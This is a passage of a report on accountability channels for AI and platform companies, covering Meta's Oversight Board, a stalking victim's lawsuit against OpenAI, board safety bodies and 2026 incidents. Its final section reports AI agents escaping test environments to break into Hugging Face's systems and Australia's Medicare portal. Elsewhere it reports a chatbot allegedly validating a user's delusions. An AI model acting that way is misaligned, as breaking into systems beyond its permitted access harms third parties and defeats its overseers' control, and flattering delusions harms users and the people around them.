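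Meta, then called Facebook, created the board after a run of scandals. The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) traces the board's creation largely to the fake Russian content that filled users' feeds before the 2016 American election and led to congressional investigations. A founding member of the board writes in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, reportedly wanted a "Supreme Court" for Facebook. After a year of workshops and public consultation, Zuckerberg promised in a letter Facebook published (2019) that the company would carry out the board's decisions on content. The board began work in 2020.

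No law required Meta to let outsiders appeal, so the board has only the powers Meta agreed to give it. The charter of the Oversight Board (2023) lists those powers and rules out any others.

### How an appeal reaches a ruling

Suppose the man who generated sexual pictures of his former colleague posts one of them on Instagram. She reports it, and Meta leaves it up. The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) let her appeal to the board once she has been through Meta's own appeals process, provided she has an active Facebook or Instagram account. The charter uses "people" to mean people registered with Meta's services. If Meta had removed the picture, the man could have appealed instead, but a friend who never reported it could not appeal.

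If the case qualifies, Meta sends her a reference number, and she has 15 days to tell the board why the decision was wrong and how it could affect others. She could not appeal if the man had sent the picture over WhatsApp or in a private Instagram message, because the bylaws exclude both. They also exclude Marketplace listings, spam, and decisions Meta makes on copyright reports or to meet a legal obligation.

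A committee of board members has up to 90 days to decide whether to take the case. If it does, the board's staff assign it to a panel of five, with at least one member from the region the post mainly affects. The full board reviews the panel's draft and can send the case to a new panel by majority vote. The board aims to publish within 90 days of announcing the case, and Meta then has seven days to act. The woman could wait six months for Meta to take down a picture that did most of its damage in the first week. An expedited review takes at most 30 days, but it happens only if Meta requests it or the co-chairs order it with Meta's consent.

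A user who appeals to the Oversight Board will probably never get a decision. In its 2024 annual report, the Oversight Board (2025) counted 558,235 appeals, a third more than in 2023, and 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. In 31 of the 65, Meta had already reversed itself and the board issued only a summary decision, which leaves about one full decision for every 16,400 appeals. One decision can settle several appeals, so an individual's chances were slightly better. At the development banks' complaint offices, by comparison, about a third of closed complaints passed the eligibility test.

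Under its charter, the board is supposed to look for cases with the greatest potential to guide future decisions and policies. The woman's case might qualify, and in 2024 the board did rule on intimate images posted without consent. But once it has ruled on one such picture, the next woman's appeal is less useful as guidance and probably has a worse chance of being chosen. The board notifies everyone whose case it turns down, which is nearly everyone who appeals.

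In 2024, a third of appeals came from the United States and Canada, and 3% came from Sub-Saharan Africa. It seems unlikely that Meta makes so few mistakes in the latter region, so these figures also raise a question about notice.

### What Meta has to hand over

For each case, Meta must supply the post, where it appeared, basic facts about the person who posted or reported it, the history of Meta's decisions on it, and the policy reason for the final decision. The panel can ask for more, such as how many people saw the post or how Meta treated similar posts. Meta may refuse if it decides that the panel doesn't reasonably need the information, that supplying it isn't technically feasible, that lawyer–client privilege covers it, or that legal, privacy or safety concerns prevent disclosure. The bylaws give the panel no way to challenge that decision.

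Unlike the World Bank's Inspection Panel, the Oversight Board has no right to read internal files or question staff. The woman who appealed has even less information, because the bylaws promise to show users Meta's reasoning only "once technically feasible".

This hardly matters for a ruling on one picture, because the panel can see the picture and read the rule. It matters much more if she wants to know why Meta's reviewers or software allowed the picture. A body that depends on a company for its evidence can also be left unable to do its work. RTÉ reported that Appeals Centre Europe, a separate body that reviews platforms' decisions for European users, had received no content from YouTube by the end of August 2025. It had decided just 29 of more than 340 eligible YouTube disputes.

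### Binding on the post, advisory on the policy

The board's power over Meta depends on what kind of answer it gives.

| What the board issues | Who starts it | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling on a post | A user or Meta | Carry it out within seven days, unless that would break the law |
| Recommendation attached to a ruling | The board | Reply publicly within 60 days |
| Policy advisory opinion | Meta, by asking for one | Reply publicly within 60 days |

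After a ruling, Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it acts on them only if it concludes it has the technical and operational capacity to do so.

The Oversight Board's power to make binding decisions is valuable. When it overturned Meta's removal of an anti-scam video posted by Taiwanese authorities, Meta had to restore the video. Appeals Centre Europe cannot bind the platforms, and RTÉ reported that in the cases where Meta responded to the Centre, the company carried out only about half of the decisions that went against it.

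Yet the largest change to come from a manipulated media case began with a failed appeal. In 2023 a Facebook user reported a clip of President Biden that had been edited to make it look as though he was touching his adult granddaughter inappropriately. In the original footage he was putting an "I Voted" sticker on her. Meta left the clip up and the user appealed. The board upheld Meta's decision in February 2024 because Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they had never said, and this clip was edited without AI and contained no false speech.

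But the board thought the rule made little sense, and recommended that Meta label altered content more widely instead of removing it. Meta could have refused, but it began labelling AI-created and AI-altered content in May 2024, according to the board's annual report. Over 29 days that October, users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. They clicked through to learn more on about 2% of the Facebook items (6 million) and 4% of the Instagram items (13 million). These figures are Meta's estimates, and they don't measure whether the labels reduced deception. The user who appealed had wanted the clip taken down, but it stayed up.

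In a more recent case, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician and ordered its removal because it contained hate speech against refugees. A real recording of the same words could have broken the same rule. The charter gives the board no power to order a change to the software that made the fake.

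### How much of the advice Meta takes

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) write that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. They report that, by the board's count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. The annual report breaks down an earlier, very similar total by status as of August 2025.

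| Status of the recommendation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta carried out part of it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already did it, but has published no proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined, omitted or reframed it | 72 | 23% |

Only the top two rows, about a third of the total, list changes that an outsider can check. The share comes near 75% only if it also includes unfinished work and work for which Meta has published no proof. (The report gives 74% of 317 recommendations, but its rows add up to 315 and give 77%.) "Adopted" is a generous word for a recommendation on which Meta has only reported progress, though some of the unfinished work will no doubt be finished, and the two verified rows had grown by 32 since the previous annual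 report.

Meta keeps its own tally of the board's recommendations. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), a summary on Meta's website, says the company had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025. The appendix lists 89 that were still open during the second half of 2025: 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long-term and two on which Meta plans no further updates. The board's figures deserve more trust than Meta's because it asks for proof before it counts a recommendation as carried out, but the board also has a reputation to protect, so neither tally is an independent assessment.

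One accepted recommendation can reach millions of people, which is the board's best reply to the charge that it hears almost nobody. On its advice, Meta now lets users who break certain rules for the first time avoid a penalty by completing a short exercise. Nearly 3 million people started the exercise in three months of 2025, and more than 80% of them finished it. The board also persuaded Meta to relax its near-total ban on using "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely meaning martyr, about people on its list of dangerous individuals. The word had led to more removals than any other. After the change, the board's data team found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word was 19.5% higher, though a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the new rule from that of events in the news.

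The board can force Meta to restore an individual post, but it can only recommend the changes that would prevent the same mistake from affecting other users. It has the most influence through these non-binding recommendations.

### Who can change the safeguards

Meta funds the board and could pressure its members by threatening to stop. To reduce that risk, it put the money in an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back what it has given. The trustees approve the budget and formally appoint the board's members, who serve three-year terms for up to nine years in all. Members' pay doesn't depend on how they vote, and the trustees can remove them only for breaking the code of conduct, not for their rulings. When the board needs more money, the trustees ask Meta for it, so the members who judge Meta's decisions don't have to.

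The company had more say in choosing members at the start. Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) announced that the company would pick a small first group of members, who would then help choose the rest. The board now chooses its own new members, but Meta still appoints the trustees who confirm them. The term limits work in practice. Two of the original co-chairs gave up those posts in April 2026 when their terms ended, as Carozza and San Martín announced in *Oversight Board Leadership Update*.

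The rules themselves are harder to protect, because different people control different parts of them.

| Rules about | Who can change them |
|---|---|
| The board's basic powers (the charter) | Meta, a majority of the board and a majority of the individual trustees, all together |
| The board's membership and committees | Two-thirds of the board, with the trustees' consent |
| How the board reviews cases | Two-thirds of the board, with the consent of the trustees and Meta |
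| What Meta must supply, and which content is excluded | Meta, with the trustees' consent, and two-thirds of the board if the change takes away an existing authority |
| Who may appeal | Meta, with the trustees' consent |

Meta therefore can't abolish binding rulings by itself. It can change the conditions for an appeal after consulting the board, even if the board disagrees. It also needs the trustees' consent, but it appointed the trustees and they can't refuse unreasonably. The charter still guarantees people who posted or reported the content access to an appeal.

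Meta has more leverage over the next payment, since "irrevocable" protects only money already in the trust. A $30 million contribution in 2024 was to last through 2027. In April 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that Meta had considered dropping the board, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* reported that Meta added the money in May to keep the board going through 2028. It is hard to tell whether this is a cut, because the board's annual report describes the $30 million as a single contribution, while CNA describes it as at least $30 million a year for three years. If CNA is right, the $13 million is less than half of what Meta previously gave each year.

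The founding member who wrote in Just Security admits that relying on one company's money is a vulnerability and would prefer a fund paid for by the whole industry, but insists that the money has not compromised the board's independence. The board has criticised Meta in public. In January 2025 Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on topics such as immigration and gender identity. In April the board rebuked the company for acting "hastily", and Meta still renewed the funding a year later.

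The rebuke did not reverse the changes, however. The board judges posts by Meta's content policies and values, paying particular attention to human rights norms on free expression. Meta can rewrite its policies whenever it likes, including before the next appeal, whereas IFC's directors had to dispute what their policy meant after an investigation had found a breach.

### When there is no decision to appeal

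On a Saturday in October 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, Meta's automated systems disabled the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump that had planned nationwide demonstrations for that day. Meta restored the account and apologised the following Monday, blaming software that had reacted to unusually high activity. In Brazil, technical restrictions affected the accounts of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva days before he faced a runoff election.

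The board's co-chairs responded on the Tuesday with a statement (Oversight Board, 2026) that described "recurrent enforcement failures", according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026). They argued that No Kings should have been in Meta's cross-check programme, which gives prominent accounts an extra review before Meta acts against them. They also found it unclear why Meta's election team had not fixed the problem sooner, which a body with a right to question engineers could have tried to find out. Brazil's top electoral court gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it was treating both candidates equally, and The National reported that the court had doubled a daily fine.

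The board's remit has widened since 2025. Its bylaws had listed profiles, pages and groups as possible future subjects of appeal. In late 2025 it agreed to review Meta's approach to disabling accounts for the first time, which Turner presents as a gain in transparency. By June 2026 the board was raising "due process concerns" about how Meta bans people, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). In December it took up the case of an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name, according to the board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Losing an account matters more to many users than losing one post, but a ban is still a decision about what one person may do on the platform.

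The board can consider how Meta builds its products when Meta asks for advice. Meta asked about extending Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to one another's posts, beyond the United States. The board gave its opinion, which Meta did not have to follow. In September 2026, the board was still warning of risks as Meta prepared to test the feature in 16 Latin American countries, according to *Meta* (2026), a report on the German site FinanzNachrichten.

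Yoshino and Lemos concede that the board is "far from perfect" and a work in progress, and say that content moderation differs from AI governance. They argue that AI governance could still borrow the board's structure, with its binding decisions, protected funding and published reasons. But it is harder to identify a decision to appeal when the complaint is about a chatbot's answer. Meta's board can review a post because Meta's staff or software chose to keep or remove it. No moderator approved the chatbot answer that gave the man dangerous advice about two medicines. That answer resulted from choices about training, testing and release that the company made months earlier for all users, and an appeal body modelled on Meta's would have no power to review those choices.

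## What frontier developers' own channels offer outsiders

A person harmed by a chatbot can write to the company that built it, although she has no post to appeal, as a social media user might. Developers take messages from the public through several kinds of channel, each with its own purpose.

| Channel | Who mainly uses it | What the sender can get | What binds the company to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
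| Abuse or content report | People who see or suffer misuse | Action against an account or a piece of content | Mostly the company's own policies |
| Privacy request | People whose personal data the company holds, customers or not | Access, correction or deletion | Privacy law where it applies. In California the company has 45 days, which it may extend once to 90 |
| Security or model-flaw report | Researchers who find a weakness | A fix, sometimes a payment | The terms of the company's reporting programme |
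| Integrity line | Mainly staff and contractors | An internal investigation | Company policy and, for some safety staff, California law |

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also name a contact for copyright complaints.

A privacy request puts the sender in the strongest position, because a statute sets the deadline and a regulator can enforce it. But such a request covers very little. The woman whose former colleague made sexual pictures of her could ask the developer to delete any photograph of her that it holds, but the statute doesn't oblige the company to explain why its filter let the pictures through. A flaw report might get the filter repaired and may even earn the researcher who sends it a reward, but nobody has to tell the woman.

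An abuse report comes closest to what she needs, since it concerns what someone did to her with the company's product. Outsiders can rarely see what a company does with such a report. A lawsuit filed in San Francisco in April 2026 gives an unusually full account of one such report.

### A report about a stalker

A plaintiff suing OpenAI under the name Jane Doe accuses the company of ignoring her warning about a former boyfriend. The details below are allegations from her law firm Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), not findings by a court.

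Doe says that her ex-boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, spent months talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that he had cured sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. After she ended the relationship, he used GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to write dozens of reports about her styled as psychological assessments. One rated his integrity at 96% and hers at 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

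On 28 August 2025 OpenAI closed his account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the same day OpenAI rejected the appeal and told him it would consider no more. The next day OpenAI wrote that it had made a mistake, restored his access and apologised. When he complained that his paid subscription was still missing, he included a link to one of his reports, which had Doe's full name in the title. OpenAI's trust and safety team replied about how to log in.

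Doe knew about these exchanges because he had blind-copied her on them. On 13 November he copied her on another email to OpenAI, and she forwarded it to the same two company addresses with her own report. She named him as her stalker, gave his email address, described the psychological reports, asked for a permanent ban and offered to supply documents. A support worker who gave only a first name replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that the company was reviewing it carefully. She says she heard nothing more.

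Over the next eight weeks he left her threatening voicemails and used ChatGPT to encode a threat, which he sent to her and her family. Police arrested him in January, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, then ordered his release on 8 April 2026 because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time. Doe sued the next day.

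By her account, OpenAI treated the two people who wrote to it very differently.

| | The man, appealing his ban | Doe, reporting him |
|---|---|---|
| Message to OpenAI | 28 August 2025 | 13 November 2025 |
| First reply | Acknowledgement the same day | Acknowledgement the next day |
| Decision | Ban upheld the same day, lifted the next | None that reached her |
| Reason | OpenAI had "incorrectly deactivated" the account | None |
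| Later contact | Help with his subscription within two days | None until her lawyers wrote in April 2026 |

OpenAI had a procedure for a customer to appeal the loss of his account. It may also have had one for the woman he was harassing, but she saw nothing from it beyond a first reply. The handling of the man's appeal was flawed too. OpenAI reversed its decision within a day, and its email didn't explain what it had got wrong about the weapons label.

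Doe's lawyers filed the emails as exhibits, so the exchange is the best-supported part of her case. Her claims about what OpenAI's staff knew are weaker, because she had not seen the man's chats when she sued. For example, she alleges that the account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" when an employee reviewed and restored it. But her evidence for that title is a screenshot the man sent her around 25 September, almost four weeks after OpenAI restored the account, and it doesn't show whether the conversation existed in August. After reading the exhibits, the law professor Eugene Volokh guessed that a second title, "Fetal suffocation calculation", referred to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women starves the fetus of oxygen, not to a plan for violence, as it might sound. He wrote this in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026),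 a post on his legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the lawsuit, had suspended the relevant accounts and had kept improving how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). The company also said it had suspended the man's account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Doe's lawyers say OpenAI agreed on 9 April to suspend it, after they had told the company they were going to court. OpenAI's statement that it was first informed in April is also hard to reconcile with the support worker's reply in November, unless it meant that it first heard from Doe's lawyers, or about the man's release, in April.

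### Where the report stopped

Doe got through the notice stage because the man sent her reports that ChatGPT had written, told her how much he relied on it, and copied her into his exchanges with OpenAI. If he had written reports about another woman and sent them only to her employer, that woman might never have learned which system produced them or that OpenAI had once banned him. Intake also worked, since Doe needed only an email address and got a reply from a person within a day.

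After that, nobody outside OpenAI, including Doe, can tell where her complaint failed. Perhaps no one opened the man's account, or someone looked and decided that he had broken no rule, or the company warned him privately. These would be failures of eligibility, fact-finding or communication, and each would need a different fix.

OpenAI could have had decent reasons for saying little. A stalker can file abuse reports too, and a company that closed accounts on one person's word would let him silence his victim. The company therefore has to hear from the account holder, or at least check what the account holder did. It also owes account holders some privacy, which limits what it can tell a stranger about their chats. But a company can still give complainants a reference number, tell them when its review is over and whether it acted, and let them ask for a second review. Even Meta's Oversight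 Board notifies people when it turns down their cases.

A ban in November would have made it harder for the man to use ChatGPT on the threat he encoded at the end of December. It might not have stopped him, because he could have opened another account or used another company's chatbot, and most of the threats Doe describes came by voicemail and text.

### What the court added

On 8 April, the day of the release order, Doe's lawyers asked OpenAI to permanently close the man's account, tell her if he tried to come back, warn the police and any other people he was targeting, and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI agreed to suspend the account "pending a full review" and to take steps against new ones, but did not commit to the rest, according to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). Her lawyers filed that application on Friday 10 April,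 and on Monday 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May. He also ordered it to give her lawyers the chat logs by 17 April, which her November report could not compel it to do.

The court's order raised a constitutional problem that a company's own procedure would largely avoid. OpenAI's lawyers argued that barring someone from ChatGPT for every purpose would restrict too much lawful speech. They relied on *Packingham v. North Carolina*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. Volokh agreed that the order raised serious First Amendment concerns, partly because the man was not a party to the case and the judge had not heard from him. But he pointed out that the First Amendment would not prevent OpenAI from cutting the man off itself. Although a company's own procedure is the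 weakest mechanism and a court the strongest, the company has more freedom here because it can act on a stranger's complaint under its terms of use without resolving how far a judge may limit someone's access to a chatbot.

Public reports don't make clear what the court decided on 6 May. Besides a ban, Doe wants damages and an order that would, among other things, stop ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026). One of her claims is negligent entrustment, the theory that someone who gives a dangerous thing to a person they know to be unfit shares the blame for the resulting harm. Her November report is her best evidence that OpenAI knew the user was unfit. An unanswered complaint can therefore become a legal liability, which gives a company a reason to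 investigate properly but also gives a less scrupulous one a reason to make its reporting address hard to find.

Before Doe sued, lawyers had already asked the same court to coordinate a group of ChatGPT product liability cases, which eventually numbered 12. Five of the eight cases described in their motion concerned deaths, two of them of teenagers, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In those five cases, the lawyers say ChatGPT harmed the users who died. Doe is complaining about what someone else did with ChatGPT, so she must also persuade the court that OpenAI owed a duty of care to a person outside the conversation.

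### A committee at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic

If support staff don't deal with a complaint, the complainant may want to take it to someone more senior. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a board-level body with safety responsibilities, but neither company created it to decide complaints.

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left the committee that September, when the company made it an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's leaders brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and it can delay a release until it is satisfied. During OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured commitments that keep the committee under the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and let the committee require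 safety measures, up to halting a release. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but can attend the for-profit company's board meetings only as an observer.

These powers are substantial, and they bear on Doe's complaint. She alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to validate whatever its users believed, and the committee could order the company to fix that sort of flaw before a launch. But it may never hear of her case. Unless the committee reads letters from outsiders, an employee has to decide that a report deserves its attention, and that employee may work for the managers whose conduct is in question. A single harassment report that the support desk had already answered would be easy to leave out of a briefing. OpenAI has published the committee's main powers and the recommendations from its 2024 review, but the public cannot follow the committee's discussions.

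The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the directors, and eventually a majority of the board. Directors chosen this way are meant to give more weight to the public when its interests conflict with those of investors. A trustee who learned that the company was ignoring people it had harmed could raise this with the directors or eventually choose different ones. That might change the company's habits over several years, but it would be a very indirect way for a stalking victim to get the stalker's account reviewed.

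Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees could be held to their purpose by the company itself and by groups of stockholders who had owned enough shares for long enough. A sufficiently large majority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. As with Delaware's benefit corporations, people with a stake in the company enforce an arrangement meant to benefit the public.

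Neither body can be expected to handle complaints alone, because part-time directors and trustees can't read thousands of abuse reports. The World Bank's directors rely on reports from the Inspection Panel. OpenAI's committee has the authority to use such a report, but it would need an office to write one.

### What an investigator could measure

An office of that kind would also need a standard to judge complaints against, as the Inspection Panel has in the World Bank's own policies. The nearest equivalents at AI developers are their frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

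Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. On governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, the median was 20%. A company that copied the best governance commitment its peers had made on each criterion would have scored 75%, so gaps in the science don't explain all of the low scores. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of a senior executive dedicated to risk.

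The wording of the frameworks would cause an investigator as much trouble as the gaps. Many use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and often leave it unclear who makes the final decision. The International Finance Corporation persuaded its board that it had broken no policy because the policy didn't mention borrowers. A developer could defend itself even more easily if its policy only promised to consider doing something. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification, so a complainant would have to establish which version was in force when she was harmed.

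The scoring involves judgement, and SaferAI, which produced the study, also helped develop the benchmark. The scores measure what companies promised in writing, and a careful company may do more than that. But a complainant who wants a compliance review can only hold a company to its written promises.

Even a perfect safety framework might not help Doe, because these documents deal with catastrophic risks and a campaign against one woman isn't one. OpenAI's usage policies fit her case much better. According to her complaint, they prohibited harassment, intimidation and the profiling of individuals, and an investigator with access to the chats could quickly have checked whether the man broke them. But usage policies govern customers' behavior, so a finding against OpenAI would require a further rule on how its staff must treat a report from someone a customer has harmed, with a deadline and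 a duty to reply.

### Staff have a route to the directors

California already requires something similar for certain employees. Since January 2026, the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel to staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's safety rules. The company must send each person who reports a monthly update on the investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with an officer or director accused in the report.

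Doe waited nearly five months between the support worker's reply and her lawyers' first contact with OpenAI. Under these rules, a safety employee would have received four updates in that time, and the directors would have seen the employee's report at least once.

Companies have reasons to give staff this privilege. Staff know more than outsiders, are few enough for a company to investigate each report, and risk their jobs by speaking up. But they often don't see what happens after release. An engineer may know that an image filter is weak without knowing whom it has hurt. Someone depicted in an image that got past the filter knows how it hurt her, even if she knows nothing about the filter, and a board that hears only from staff will miss that evidence.

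### Section 301 and what a stock market listing would change

Listed American companies have had to run a board-level complaint procedure for more than twenty years. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under Section 301, a company's audit committee, the independent directors who oversee its accounts, must set up procedures for "the receipt, retention, and treatment of complaints" about accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing. The procedures must also let employees raise concerns about questionable accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously.

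Only the provision on anonymity is restricted to employees. The general duty covers complaints the company receives from anyone, so suppliers and customers can use the procedure too. Section 301 also requires the company to fund the committee's advisers, so the directors can hire their own lawyers or accountants to investigate a complaint without relying on the managers it concerns. In these respects, Section 301 is close to what an affected person would want from an AI developer.

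The procedure covers only complaints about accounting matters. If an AI agent broke into a small firm's servers during a test, the firm could use the procedure to allege that the developer had hidden the likely cost of such claims from its accounts, but not to ask why the agent got out of the test environment. The section also gives complainants no right to an answer. When the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote the detailed rule in 2003, it left each audit committee to design its own procedure.

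Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are already listed on American exchanges, so section 301 applies to them. If OpenAI or Anthropic went public there, it would also have to adopt such a procedure, but this would do very little for people harmed by its models unless their complaint was about the company's accounting or auditing.

The choice of exchange could matter more. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to publish a way for interested parties, not only shareholders, to contact the independent directors directly. A company may use its audit committee's complaint procedure for this. Nasdaq, where Alphabet and Meta are listed, has no such rule. A New York listing would therefore give someone like Doe a published way to reach the directors about any subject. This would still be less than a complaint mechanism, because the exchange doesn't require the directors to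 investigate or answer what they receive, but they would find it harder to claim later that nobody had told them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is not a law, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single way of testing.

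Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and make sure they don't break into computer systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will also assess them. An independent board committee will receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and will ensure that the company fixes any problems they identify. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from the partisan outlet The Western Journal, quotes all four promises from the text that the White House released.

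The fourth promise would give every signatory a board committee with an explicit duty to see that problems are fixed, but none of the four promises gives outsiders a way to bring a problem to that committee. The committee hears from the people who run the controls and the people who audit them, so it learns of a failure only if one of them notices and reports it. The quoted passages also contain no promise to publish what the committee receives or decides.

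The companies could add a way for the public to complain without renegotiating the accord. They agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, and they accepted that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law as the technology develops. Either the standards or a law could require the committee to accept and answer outside complaints. For now, if an AI agent enters a firm's servers, the firm may have logs that prove a control failed, but the accord gives it no way to send them to the directors responsible for getting the control fixed.

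## Agent intrusions in 2026: harmed parties who were not told

When an AI agent breaks into a firm's servers, the firm can complain to the developer only if it knows about the intrusion and whose agent it was. In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during training and tests, and several of those organisations did not notice at the time.

### Hugging Face finds an intruder it can't identify

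Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026 an intruder took control of parts of the systems behind the site, collected passwords and keys, and copied four private code repositories. The company's own monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort alerts, detected the intrusion.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that autonomous AI agents had carried out the whole attack. The company had reconstructed their movements from more than 17,000 recorded events, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agents they were. It suspected that they ran on either a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or a model that anyone can download. In fact, they were running on OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased, during an internal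 test of hacking skills.

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew at first that OpenAI's agents were involved in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff to strange activity in the company's own research systems. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced its role the next day.

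Once Hugging Face knew the source of the intrusion, it could have sued, but it had no quicker way to demand OpenAI's logs. Everything OpenAI gave it was voluntary. OpenAI (2026) describes a joint investigation, contributions to Hugging Face's own review, and access to OpenAI's models to help Hugging Face strengthen its defences.

Other people affected by the attack had less bargaining power. The agents had also used four accounts on four other services, with credentials already exposed online. OpenAI promised to notify the services' owners directly, but did not promise to notify the account holders. Its technical report identifies one of the services only as "Organization 1", so an account holder there cannot tell from the report that it concerns her.

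### An email to Medicare's tip-off inbox

The government agency Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister later tabled in parliament, to reconstruct what happened next.

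OpenAI discovered the intrusion while reviewing billions of its agents' past runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after the break-in. The company emailed Services Australia about four weeks later, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. That was just under 83 days after the break-in, or 84 counting from 18 June, the US date of the break-in.

The email went to an inbox where members of the public can report security flaws. OpenAI's security team reported a "security vulnerability", described what its model had done, said it had no evidence that the model had seen patient records, and offered a briefing. Staff at Services Australia found the message about 35 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. After the weekend they began testing whether the flaw was real, and confirmed it on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion nine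 days after the email arrived.

OpenAI had reported a break-in as if it were a bug, and Services Australia handled it as one. Checking first that the problem exists makes sense for a bug report, but after an intrusion by a known company, it is more urgent to find out what else the intruder accessed, and the company has the best record of that. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, investigators were still examining three other public bodies' systems when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach. He said he had expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, particularly about the delay.

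| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Who detected it | Hugging Face, within days | OpenAI, about eight weeks later |
| OpenAI linked it to its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned who was responsible | 21 July | 23 September |

### Three companies and a German wiki

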